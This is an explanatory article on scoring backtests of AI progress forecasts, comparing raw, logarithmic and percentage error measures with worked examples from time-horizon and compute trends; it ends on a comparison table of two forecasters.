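# Error measures for backtests of AI trend forecasts

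## What does it mean to score a trend forecast against the past?

A backtest checks a forecasting method on events that have already happened. The forecaster picks a past date, gives the method only the data up to that date, and compares its forecasts with what happened next. Economists have tested methods this way for decades. People who study AI now do the same with measures of AI progress, many of which have grown by a fairly steady multiple each year. They need an error measure, or score, which is a rule for turning the gap between forecast and fact into a number. When a series grows this fast, the choice of error measure can change which forecast looks better.

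### How a backtest runs

The date at which the data stop is the forecast origin. Take the best-known series from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A backtest of the trend might put the origin at the end of 2023. The forecaster sets aside every model released later, fits a line to the rest, and extends the line to the end of 2024. The twelve months between the origin and the date forecast are the lead time. The value that METR later measured is the outturn, and the error here is forecast minus outturn, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. (Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, subtract the other way round, so it pays to check the sign before comparing two papers.)

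*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, sets up a test of this kind. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizons of leading models released before coding agents took off, then compares the line with models measured afterwards. The paper notes that this check cannot validate the future path. The same is true of every backtest, which provides evidence about a method only over the period tested.

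A close fit to existing data is not enough to validate a forecast, because rival curves can fit the same data about equally well and then diverge. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an S-shaped curve in place of METR's exponential and, with few models available, evaluates the fit on the same data used to fit the curve. The two projections nearly coincide until about July 2026. After that, METR's keeps rising and the other flattens, so only later data can distinguish between them. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report continued fast progress, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau, though they also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

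Testing a forecast from a single origin is fragile because one outlier or sudden shift in level near the origin can make a poor model beat a better one (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). AI had such a shift when the first reasoning models arrived, which were trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates a capability index from October 2024, just as these models were arriving, and calls that starting date "in some sense maximally pessimistic". The usual remedy is to roll the origin, which means moving it forward by, say, three months, fitting the trend again, forecasting again, and repeating until the data run out. Tashman (2000), a review of how forecasters run such tests, recommends this for single series, with coefficients re-estimated at each origin and more than one test period.

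Rolling the origin produces many errors, and the forecaster can either hold the origin fixed and compare them across lead times or hold the lead time fixed and compare them across origins. Averaging all the errors together mixes easy three-month forecasts with hard three-year ones. Starting from an early origin leaves more outturns to score against but less data to fit. This trade-off is harder to manage in AI, where the series are short. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, had 12 frontier models spread over six years.

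Later knowledge can also leak into a backtest. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 very short tasks to measure models from before 2023, so nobody in 2019 had a time horizon for GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. A backtest with an origin in 2021 therefore tests what the trend would have predicted if someone had already been keeping the series. A subtler leak occurs when a forecaster chooses an exponential today because it fitted well through 2025, then "tests" it from 2022.

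### Single numbers and distributions

A point forecast is a single number, while a predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes. Forecasters often summarise a distribution by a few of its quantiles. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the median as 24 hours, the 20th percentile as about 15 hours and the 80th as about 40 hours. She thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below the median, and had a 20% chance of falling below the 20th percentile, also called the 20% quantile. The mean, by contrast, is the average of all outcomes weighted by their probability, so a small chance of a very high value pulls it up.

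Cotra's range extends 9 hours below the median and 16 above, but it is almost even in ratios, since 24 is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is about 1.7 times 24. Equal distances on a log scale stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as long as the step from 10 to 20, and the two sides of Cotra's range look almost equal. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. This suits a forecaster who thinks a miss by a factor of two is about as likely in either direction. The median of a lognormal distribution is at the center of the bell on the log scale, and the mean is higher. A lognormal distribution fitted roughly to Cotra's three numbers has a mean of about 28 hours, so a forecaster with those beliefs who was asked for one number could honestly report either the median, 24, or the mean, 28.

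### Which AI series people forecast

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the cleanest exponential. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that it grows by a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models, doubling every 5.2 months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites growth by a factor of 4 to 6 a year since 2010. Training compute has no maximum by definition, although money and electricity might limit it.

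The price of a given capability, such as the cost of reaching a fixed score on a fixed test, falls as AI improves. It can fall by a constant factor each year for years, approaching zero without reaching it, so on a log scale it is a downward line with no floor. A price forecast that is too low therefore overestimates progress, whereas for most measures a low forecast underestimates it.

Time horizons have also grown roughly exponentially. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 at 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes, with a doubling every 207 days along the fitted trend. To get each figure they fit a curve for the probability p that a model completes a task taking a human time t:

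p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1; β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer; and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and p is one half.

Benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, cannot exceed 100%. Scores tend to follow an S-shape as models improve, rising slowly at both ends, so an exponential fitted to the steep middle will eventually forecast a score above 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same capability can often be tracked with either a bounded or an unbounded measure. In its example, two software engineers use coding agents. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants it to be right within each interval, so the best possible result is 100%. The other wants the longest task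 that the agent can do at a tolerable error rate, which has no maximum. The formula above covers both cases. p approaches 1 as h grows if the task length t is fixed, but h can rise indefinitely if p is fixed at one half. The available tasks may still limit how much of an unbounded quantity can be measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

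Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one scale with no fixed maximum, which avoids the ceiling of any single test. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI. This growth isn't exponential. Fogelson and colleagues note that indices of this type rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in points corresponds to multiplying compute by a roughly constant factor. Index points are also hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast the index with METR's measure, which has units that anyone can picture. Because the index's zero is arbitrary, it also makes no sense to call a forecast of the index 10% too high.

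### A running example

Suppose a time horizon is 60 minutes at the forecast origin and 240 minutes twelve months later, which is two doublings. One forecaster had expected one doubling a year and another had expected three.

| | Doublings in the year | Time horizon after 12 months | Error in doublings | Error in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low forecast | 1 | 120 minutes | −1 | −120 |
| Outturn | 2 | 240 minutes | | |
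| High forecast | 3 | 480 minutes | +1 | +240 |

The numbers are invented, but the rates are realistic. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over its whole series and about 131 days for models since 2023, or 1.9 and 2.8 doublings a year. Two forecasters who fitted trends to different periods of the same data could differ by almost as much as the high forecast and the actual result do here.

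Both forecasters got the growth rate wrong by one doubling a year, but the high forecast missed by twice as many minutes. Several common measures square the errors, which makes the high forecast's error four times as large (57,600 against 14,400). The gap also widens with lead time. If all three rates continue for a second year, the actual value is 960 minutes and the forecasts are 240 and 3,840, so the errors are 720 and 2,880 minutes. The high forecast's error is now four times as large before any squaring, although both forecasters are still wrong about growth by the same amount.

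Measuring the error as a ratio, through its logarithm, removes this imbalance.

### Why raw errors fail across series

The problem gets worse when an analyst averages errors over series of different sizes. The standard example is the M-Competition, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis organised and whose results appeared in 1982. It compared the errors of 21 extrapolation methods, generally on 1,001 economic time series. One way to rank the methods was by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. A Bayesian method ranked best on that measure, and Arnold Zellner argued in 1986 that it was therefore the most accurate.

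*Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) reports that Chris Chatfield reexamined the data two years later and found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the root-mean-square rankings, while the other 996 had little effect. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) reached the same conclusion and attributed it to scale. A method could win by doing well on a few series with large values.

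Armstrong and Collopy then tested how much this matters. They split 90 of the annual series into five groups of 18, ranked 11 forecasting methods within each group and checked whether the rankings agreed, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. They ran a similar test on 101 quarterly series. The average correlation was 0.20 for rankings by root-mean-square error and 0.70 for rankings by a much cruder measure, the share of series on which a method beats a forecast of no change. They calculated that, for annual forecasts one year ahead, an analyst using root-mean-square error would need 170 series to get results as reliable as the cruder measure gives with 18, and nobody has that many independent series on AI progress.

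Chatfield's problem would be extreme for an AI analyst who pooled raw errors across series. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A 1% miss on that figure is 5 × 10²⁴, far larger than any conceivable miss in minutes or percentage points. Using a single series doesn't help much. A time-horizon forecast that is 10% too high is off by a fifth of a second for GPT-2 and by 11 minutes for o3, about 3,300 times as much. In a rolling-origin test scored in raw units, the last few origins would determine nearly all of the score.

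Raw errors are useful for judging how a forecast affects decisions. Armstrong and Collopy limit their warning to comparisons across series and rate root-mean-square error as good for its relation to decisions, because losses usually depend on the size of the error in its original units. Someone who has ordered too much stock pays for each surplus item, whatever percentage of the total it makes up.

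### What a score is for

People use scores to compare methods, to reveal bias (a tendency to miss in one direction), and to check whether forecasters' stated uncertainty deserves belief. No single number does all three. Suppose one method had produced both forecasts in the running example, the low one at one origin and the high one at another, with the same growth each time. Its average miss, ignoring direction, is one doubling, which is the figure to compare with a rival method's. If the signs are kept, the errors average to zero, so the method has no bias in its growth rate. Measured in minutes, however, the signed average is +60, so the same method appears to forecast too high.

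Neither average measures how well a forecaster judges uncertainty, because a point forecast states none. A range like Cotra's 15 to 40 hours does state it, and should contain the actual value about 60% of the time. One year's result can barely test that, and a proper test takes many such ranges. Even then, a forecaster could hit exactly 60% by giving absurdly wide ranges six times in ten and ranges sure to miss the other four times. Some scores for whole distributions penalise both inaccuracy and misplaced confidence, which makes them good for ranking methods, but a bad score doesn't show whether the method's forecasts were too low, too high or too confident.

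## Why measure the error of a growing series as a ratio?

In the running example the low forecast is half the outturn and the high forecast is twice the outturn. The ratios ½ and 2 don't yet look like errors of equal size, since a perfect forecast has a ratio of 1, and ½ is closer to 1 than 2 is. Taking the logarithm fixes this:

log error = log(forecast / outturn) = log(forecast) − log(outturn)

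In base 2, the forecast of 120 minutes has a log error of −1 and the forecast of 480 minutes has one of +1. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2015) calls forecast divided by outturn the "accuracy ratio", so some papers call the log error the log accuracy ratio.

The base of the logarithm only changes the unit. Base 2 gives the error in doublings, and base 10 gives it in factors of ten. Most papers use natural logarithms because a small natural-log error is close to the percentage error.

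| Forecast too high by a factor of | Doublings (base 2) | Orders of magnitude (base 10) | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.48 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 1 | 2.30 |

A forecast that is too low by the same factor has the same log error with a minus sign.

Units cancel in a ratio, so the log error is the same whether a series is measured in minutes or hours. The log error also works for falling series. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. A forecast of twice the true price would have been off by about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, but the log error would have been one doubling in both years.

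### Error in the growth rate

For a series that grows exponentially, the log error has a simple meaning. Suppose the series stands at y₀ at the forecast origin and grows by an average of g doublings a year, so that after a lead time of τ years it has reached y₀ × 2^(gτ). A forecaster who expected ĝ doublings a year forecast y₀ × 2^(ĝτ). Dividing the forecast by the outturn removes y₀, and taking the logarithm to base 2 leaves

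log error = τ × (ĝ − g)

The absolute log error is therefore the lead time multiplied by the error in the average growth rate. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) derive the same result for epidemics in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. The result doesn't require steady growth, because g is an average. Over a year, a time horizon that stays flat for nine months and then doubles twice in three months has the same g as one that doubles every six months.

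If the running example continues for a second year at the same rates, the log errors grow to −2 and +2. Dividing by two years gives the error in each forecaster's growth rate, which is one doubling a year. Demographers have used this growth-rate error directly. In *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, Stoto measured how far past projections had missed the actual average growth rate, to put ranges around new projections.

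The formula assumes that the forecast starts from the actual value at the origin, but a regression line usually doesn't pass through the last data point. If the line is at 75 minutes when the best model's time horizon is 60, the forecast is 0.32 doublings too high on the first day. That gap stays in the log error at every lead time, even if the growth rate is right. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested forecasts of the cost of 62 technologies by extending the regression line without shifting it to the last observed cost. Farmer and Lafond, who tested 53 technologies, started from the last observed cost instead and found this more accurate on average, especially at short lead times.

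### Pooling different lead times

It is tempting to divide every log error by its lead time and average the results across all lead times. This would work if a wrong growth rate were the only source of error. But a series also suffers random shocks, and in Farmer and Lafond's model these accumulate: each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a shock, and later years build on wherever the shock left it. The expected squared log error is then proportional to

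τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster used to estimate growth. The τ comes from the shocks and the τ²/m from the error in the estimated growth rate.

Farmer and Lafond mostly set m to 5. The typical log error at lead time τ is then proportional to the square root of τ + τ²/m, which is 1.1 at one year, 3.2 at five years and 10 at twenty. Dividing by lead time gives 1.1, 0.63 and 0.5. A method working exactly as expected would then seem more than twice as good at twenty years as at one, and the shortest forecasts would dominate the average. Farmer and Lafond instead divide each error by that square root and by the usual size of the technology's shocks, which lets them pool all lead times and technologies.

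Dividing by lead time is roughly right when the lead time is much longer than the period used to fit the trend, because the τ² term then dominates. In AI backtests, the lead time is often shorter than the fitting period. With three years of data and a one-year lead time, shocks account for three quarters of the expected squared error under the model. Measurement noise makes dividing by very short lead times even less reliable. A 10% error in measuring a time horizon is 0.14 doublings, which becomes 0.55 doublings a year if the lead time is three months but only 0.07 if it is two years.

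Dividing the error by the lead time makes sense for expressing a single miss as an error in growth, or for comparing forecasts with similar, long lead times. For ranking methods, it is safer to report each lead time separately.

### Bias and size

A backtest with several origins produces several log errors, and there are different ways to average them. The three forecasting methods below are each tested at two origins, with errors measured in doublings. Method A's errors are the two from the running example.

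| Method | Log errors | Mean signed | Mean absolute | Root-mean-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1, +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, +2 | +1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The mean signed log error measures bias, which is zero for method A because its misses cancel. The mean absolute log error measures the size of the misses regardless of direction, and all three methods tie on it. The root-mean-square log error also measures size but gives large misses extra weight, so method C does worst.

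Bias matters because a forecaster can correct it. Halving all of method B's forecasts would have made them perfect, but no such adjustment would help A. The squared root-mean-square error equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, so comparing the two columns shows how much of the error a constant correction could have removed. It is easy to be overconfident about a bias estimated from AI data, because two origins three months apart share most of their data and many of the same surprises. B's two errors might therefore amount to a single observation.

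Few readers think in logarithms, so it helps to convert the average log error back into a factor. A mean absolute log error of 1 doubling means that forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2 (2¹), in either direction. The signed mean converts the same way, so B and C were too high by a factor of 2 on average. C's root-mean-square error corresponds to a factor of 2.7. If log errors are unbiased and roughly normal, about two thirds of forecasts will be off by less than the root-mean-square factor.

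A report that says forecasts were "typically" off by some factor should state which average it used. Converting a mean of logs back to a factor gives a geometric mean, so misses by factors of 1.5 and 6 average out at a factor of 3, while their ordinary average is 3.75. Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, prefer the median absolute log error. They work on space weather, where the number of electrons hitting a satellite varies by orders of magnitude. For one model, half of the errors were smaller than a factor of 1.35. For another, the figure was 2.80, and removing one extremely high forecast only lowered it to 2.78. The median is also the easiest to interpret, since "half of the forecasts were within a factor of 2.8" needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

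Morley and colleagues also warn against taking logarithms first and then calculating a percentage error, a mistake they found in several published studies. Suppose a forecaster expects a training run to use 10²⁵ operations and it actually uses 10²⁶. The base-10 logarithms are 25 and 26, so the percentage error is under 4%, even though the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. This percentage also changes with the units, whereas a log error does not.

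### What a least-squares fit predicts

People who extrapolate AI trends usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of the data by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared log errors. Tofallis proves that a model fitted this way predicts the geometric mean of the outcome. In Tofallis's simulations, log error also worked better than percentage error for choosing between models.

Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be 60, 240 or 960 minutes, and the forecaster must forecast a single number, c. The sum of squared differences between log c and the logarithms of the three outcomes is smallest when log c is the average of those logarithms. That makes c the geometric mean, 240 minutes, rather than the ordinary mean, 420 minutes.

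*Backtesting forecast accuracy* (2015) notes that the geometric mean of a lognormal quantity equals its median, so a trend line fitted to the quantity's logarithms is a forecast of the median. Farmer and Lafond present their cost forecasts as medians for this reason. They add that the median is simpler and more robust than the mean because it doesn't require an estimate of the variance.

The mean of a lognormal quantity is higher than the median by a factor of exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2, the mean is 27% above the median, and if it is a factor of 3, the mean is 83% above. This matters when forecasts are added up. If a planner uses a trend of this kind to forecast the power use of fifty data centers, each uncertain by a factor of 2, the planner should expect the total to be 27% higher than the sum of the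 forecasts, even though no single forecast is biased in log terms.

### Zeros and negative values

Zero has no logarithm, so the log error is undefined if the forecast or the actual value is zero. In AI this happens when a model solves none of the problems in a benchmark or when a company makes a paid service free. Negative numbers have no real logarithm either, so the log error is also undefined when, for example, a straight line fitted to a falling price eventually forecasts a price below zero.

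Analysts often handle zeros by adding a constant, usually 1, to both the forecast and the actual value before taking logarithms. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists forecasting competitions that scored entries this way, including one on grocery sales. But the error then depends on the unit of measurement. If the forecast is a time horizon of one minute and the actual value is zero, the error is 1 doubling in minutes, 5.9 doublings in seconds and 0.02 doublings in hours.

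Economists have the same problem when they estimate an effect such as that of a training program on earnings, and some people earn nothing. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that if the program changes how many people have zero earnings, a researcher can get an effect of any size by changing the units. The result covers every function that behaves like a logarithm for large values and is defined at zero, so switching to another such function won't help. They also replicated published papers that had used one of these functions. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in converting dollars to cents, changed the estimated effect by more than 100%.

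The constant a does little harm if all the values are large. Bosse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that its effect is small for values above 5a and negligible above 50a. Adding one minute therefore hardly affects errors for time horizons of an hour or more, but it badly distorts them in the early part of METR's series. For example, a forecast of 4 seconds for GPT-2, whose time horizon was 2 seconds, is one doubling too high, but adding a minute to both figures shrinks the error to 0.05 doublings.

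Morley and colleagues instead raise any forecast or observed value below the limit of measurement to that limit. This suits cases where a zero means "too small to detect". A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem would fail all 50 problems in a test about 60% of the time, so a score of zero is poor evidence that a model has no ability. But if most observed values are at the limit, this method overstates forecasters' skill, because someone who always forecasts "nothing detectable" will score very well.

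For a scale whose zero is arbitrary, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difference in points is a better error measure than a ratio. Adding a constant to the scores does not make their ratio meaningful. The index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the difference in points already behaves much like a log error.

### When absolute amounts matter

Equal log errors can have very different consequences. Suppose a utility forecasts that one data center will need 5 megawatts and another 500, and they turn out to need 10 and 1,000. Both forecasts are too low by a factor of two, but the first leaves the utility 5 megawatts short and the second leaves it 500 short. The consequences also depend on the direction of the error. If a site needs 100 megawatts, a forecast of 50 means a shortage of 50 megawatts, and a forecast of 200 means 100 megawatts of idle capacity. Which is worse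 depends on how much a blackout and a spare power plant would cost, and the log error doesn't account for either.

*Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) gives an example with three sets of errors for six areas of different sizes. The average percentage error, which is nearly the same as the average log error when misses are small, is lowest for the set that is much less accurate for the largest area. A loss function that gives more weight to large areas ranks the three sets in reverse order.

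Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring epidemic forecasts on the log scale in addition to the raw scale. The weeks when hospitals are full dominate the raw score, while the log scale gives more weight to missing the start of a wave, when numbers are still small. Similarly, for forecasts of AI spending or electricity use, a log error is the better test of whether the forecaster understood the growth rate, and an error in dollars or megawatts comes closer to measuring the mistake's consequences.

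## Why does percentage error favour forecasts that are too low?

Businesses often report forecast errors as percentages. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, cites three surveys published between 1995 and 2007 in which 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error, more than used absolute or squared error. The usual summary is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

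MAPE = average of |forecast − outturn| / outturn

In the running example, both forecasts are wrong by a factor of two, but the low forecast misses the actual 240 minutes by 120, a 50% error, while the high forecast misses by 240, a 100% error. A forecast of no change, 60 minutes, would be wrong by a factor of four, yet its 75% error would still be smaller than the high forecast's.

A forecast that is too high by a factor of k has a percentage error of k − 1, and one that is too low by the same factor has an error of 1 − 1/k. The first error is always k times the second, so a tenfold miss gives an error of 900% if the forecast is too high and 90% if it is too low. Armstrong and Collopy point out that the error of a low forecast can't exceed 100%, the error from forecasting zero, while the error of a high forecast has no upper limit.

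In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the Hyndsight blog, the statistician Rob Hyndman admits that his 2006 paper with Anne Koehler wrongly said MAPE penalises positive errors more heavily. In their sign convention, a positive error means the forecast was too low.

### The forecast that minimises MAPE

Suppose a forecaster has a predictive distribution with density p(y) and must name a single number, f. The expected absolute percentage error is

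∫ (|f − y| / y) p(y) dy

If the 1/y is grouped with p(y) instead of with the miss, the integral becomes, apart from a constant factor, the expected absolute error under a distribution with density proportional to p(y)/y. The median minimises expected absolute error. Raising f slightly increases the miss for every outcome below it and reduces the miss for every outcome above it, and these effects balance when half the probability lies on each side. The best f for MAPE is therefore the median of the reweighted distribution, as Gneiting shows. The weight 1/y is largest for small outcomes, so this median is never above the ordinary one.

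In the earlier case, the outcome is equally likely to be 60, 240 or 960 minutes. The weights 1/60, 1/240 and 1/960 are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so the lowest outcome gets about three quarters of the reweighted probability. The forecast with the lowest expected percentage error is therefore 60 minutes, at 56%. Forecasting the middle value, 240, has an expected error of 125%, which is worse than the 100% error from forecasting zero.

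Percentage error can favour forecasts that are too low even when the distribution isn't skewed. *Error measures*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, uses a fair die as an example. Always forecasting the average roll, 3.5, gives a long-run MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%.

For a lognormal distribution the answer has a simple form. Let x be the natural logarithm of y, with mean m and standard deviation s. Weighting by 1/y means multiplying the normal density of x by exp(−x), and the exponent becomes

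−(x − m)²/(2s²) − x = −(x − (m − s²))²/(2s²) + constant

This is another normal curve with the same spread, centred s² lower. The forecast that minimises MAPE is therefore the original median times exp(−s²). West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, notes that this is also the mode, the peak of the density on the ordinary scale. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2, s is ln 2 and this forecast is 62% of the median. If it is half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2, the forecast is 27% of the median.

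When one standard deviation is more than a factor of about 2.5, a forecaster who reports the true median can expect a higher MAPE than one who always forecasts zero.

### Why the bias grows with lead time

Uncertainty grows with lead time, and the best forecast for MAPE depends on the square of that uncertainty. In Farmer and Lafond's model, s² is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the lead time and m is the number of past yearly changes used. Suppose m is again 5, one standard deviation is a factor of 2 after one year, and the forecaster expects a 60-minute time horizon to double twice a year.

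| Lead time | Median | Forecast that minimises MAPE | Share of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 240 minutes | 148 minutes | 62% |
| 2 years | 960 minutes | 313 minutes | 33% |
| 3 years | 3,840 minutes | 562 minutes | 15% |

The forecaster expects steady fourfold growth each year. The forecasts that minimise MAPE grow by factors of 2.5, 2.1 and 1.8, so they look like a prediction that progress will slow down.

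The problem can become extreme when there is little data. A forecaster who fits a trend to the logarithms of a dozen values has to estimate the scatter as well as the slope. Allowing for that gives the logarithm of the future value a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. West points out that the reweighting then fails because p(y)/y has no finite integral. Every forecast above zero has an infinite expected percentage error, so the best forecast by this measure is zero.

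### Choosing between methods

Few forecasters would deliberately lower their forecasts like this. The bias matters more when an analyst uses MAPE to choose between methods, because MAPE systematically favours models whose predictions are too low. Tofallis tested this with simulated data in which a random factor multiplied the true value, so the scatter grew with the level of the series. MAPE did far worse than log error.

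To see how large the effect can be with the same kind of error, suppose outcomes are lognormal, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2, and four methods differ only in how far their forecasts are from the median.

| Method forecasts | Expected MAPE | Expected absolute log error |
|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 53% | 1.17 doublings |
| 62% of the median | 51% | 0.98 doublings |
| The median | 65% | 0.80 doublings |
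| Twice the median | 163% | 1.17 doublings |

By MAPE, a method that halves every forecast beats the unbiased one. By log error, the unbiased method wins.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compares ways of combining analysts' stock price forecasts. Methods that always gave a figure below the mean or median of the forecasts generally scored better on percentage error.

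### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to divide the error by the forecast instead of the actual value, but this reverses the bias. In the running example, the low forecast scores 100% and the high one 50%. For a lognormal distribution, the best forecast is the median times exp(+s²), or 1.62 times the median when one standard deviation is a factor of 2. In the stock price comparison, the methods that gave higher figures scored better.

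Gneiting demonstrates both biases in a simulation of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows how the prices arise and forecasts the true mean each day, while an "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician's MAPE was about 18 times the pessimist's. When Gneiting divided the errors by the forecast instead of the actual price, the optimist had the lowest average error. The simulated price often falls close to zero, which makes MAPE's bias much larger than it would be for most AI series.

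A better-known proposal is the symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, which divides by the average of the two numbers:

sMAPE = average of |forecast − outturn| / ((forecast + outturn) / 2)

Under sMAPE, the low forecast scores 120/180 and the high one 240/360, so both get 67%. For positive numbers, sMAPE depends only on the ratio of forecast to outturn, and a ratio of 2 gives the same error as a ratio of ½.

Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, object that sMAPE is not symmetric in the original units. If the actual value is 240 minutes, forecasts of 120 and 360 minutes both miss by 120. MAPE gives each of them 50%, but sMAPE gives the low one 67% and the high one 40%. They found that this imbalance is worst for large errors, and that sMAPE does not always rise with the absolute error. A forecast of 380 minutes misses by 140, more than the forecast of 120 does, but its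 sMAPE is only 45%.

MAPE and sMAPE are symmetric in different senses, and Hyndman argues that whether symmetry matters depends entirely on the problem. For a series that grows by multiples, it is natural to penalise a forecast of double the actual value as much as a forecast of half, and sMAPE improves on MAPE by doing so. This symmetry in ratios means that the forecast that minimises sMAPE for a lognormal must be the median, though Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* calls it a mystery which forecast minimises sMAPE.

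The drawback of sMAPE for AI forecasts is its 200% ceiling. A tenfold miss scores 164% and a hundredfold miss scores 196%, which is only a fifth higher even though the log error is twice as large. Log error has the same symmetry as sMAPE but no ceiling.

sMAPE also has several definitions. Hyndman traces the idea to J. Scott Armstrong in 1985. A version from 1986 is half the size, and later versions put absolute value signs in different places, which changes the result when a forecast is negative. Hyndman could not reproduce the published sMAPE results of the M3 competition, a successor to the M-Competition, with any of the definitions. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, concludes that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous". Much of that case concerns sales counts with many zeros, where sMAPE is 200% whatever the forecast was.

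A simpler repair is to report the median percentage error instead of the mean. Armstrong and Collopy note that this reduces the advantage of low forecasts. In the lognormal case with a standard deviation of a factor of 2, the forecast that minimises the median percentage error is 90% of the true median, compared with 62% for MAPE.

### When percentage errors are good enough

The main argument for MAPE is that everyone understands it. "Off by 8% on average" needs no explanation, and "0.11 doublings" does.

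The bias towards low forecasts is also harmless when errors are small. A forecast that is too high by a factor of k has k times the percentage error of one that is too low by the same factor, so at a factor of 1.05 the penalty is only 5% larger. A forecaster with about 10% uncertainty would score best by lowering the forecast by 1%, compared with 9% at 30% uncertainty. As a rough guide, MAPE and log error are interchangeable for misses under about 10% and differ clearly from about 25%, where a forecast that is too high by a factor of 1.25 scores 25% and one that is too low by the same factor scores 20%.

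Some AI forecasts have errors so small that percentage error's bias towards low forecasts hardly matters. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of training data. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fits a new law called Farseer to smaller training runs and extrapolates to larger ones, with an average error of 0.50%, against 2.68% for the older Chinchilla law. *Skaling* (2026) predicts expensive runs from cheap ones with a MAPE of 0.60%. Its worst figure for the Chinchilla law, among runs with a near-optimal balance of size and data, is 3.47%. A 3.47% miss is about 3.4% to 3.5% in natural logs, so measuring error in logs instead would barely change these comparisons.

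Forecasts of what models can do are less precise. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) backtests predictions of how often a model solves a problem at least once in a given number of attempts, and measures the error in the negative logarithm of that rate. The relative error levelled off at about 10% for 1 or 100 attempts, but only somewhere below 100% for 10,000 attempts. Errors that large are hard to interpret, because a 90% error could mean that the forecast was nearly twice the actual value or a tenth of it.

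*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) reports a large empirical study in which different measures ranked forecasting methods in much the same way. This suggests that the choice of measure seldom matters for series where typical misses are modest, but it provides little evidence about series that quadruple in a year.

### What this means for AI forecasts

A backtest might include one-year forecasts from two origins, with a time horizon of 60 minutes at each. In the year after the first origin, the time horizon doubles once, to 120 minutes. In the year after the second, it doubles three times, to 480 minutes. A slow forecaster predicts one doubling both times and a fast forecaster predicts three, so each is exactly right once and wrong by a factor of four once.

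| | Error when growth was slow | Error when growth was fast | MAPE | Mean absolute log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow forecaster | 0% | 75% | 37.5% | 1 doubling |
| Fast forecaster | 300% | 0% | 150% | 1 doubling |

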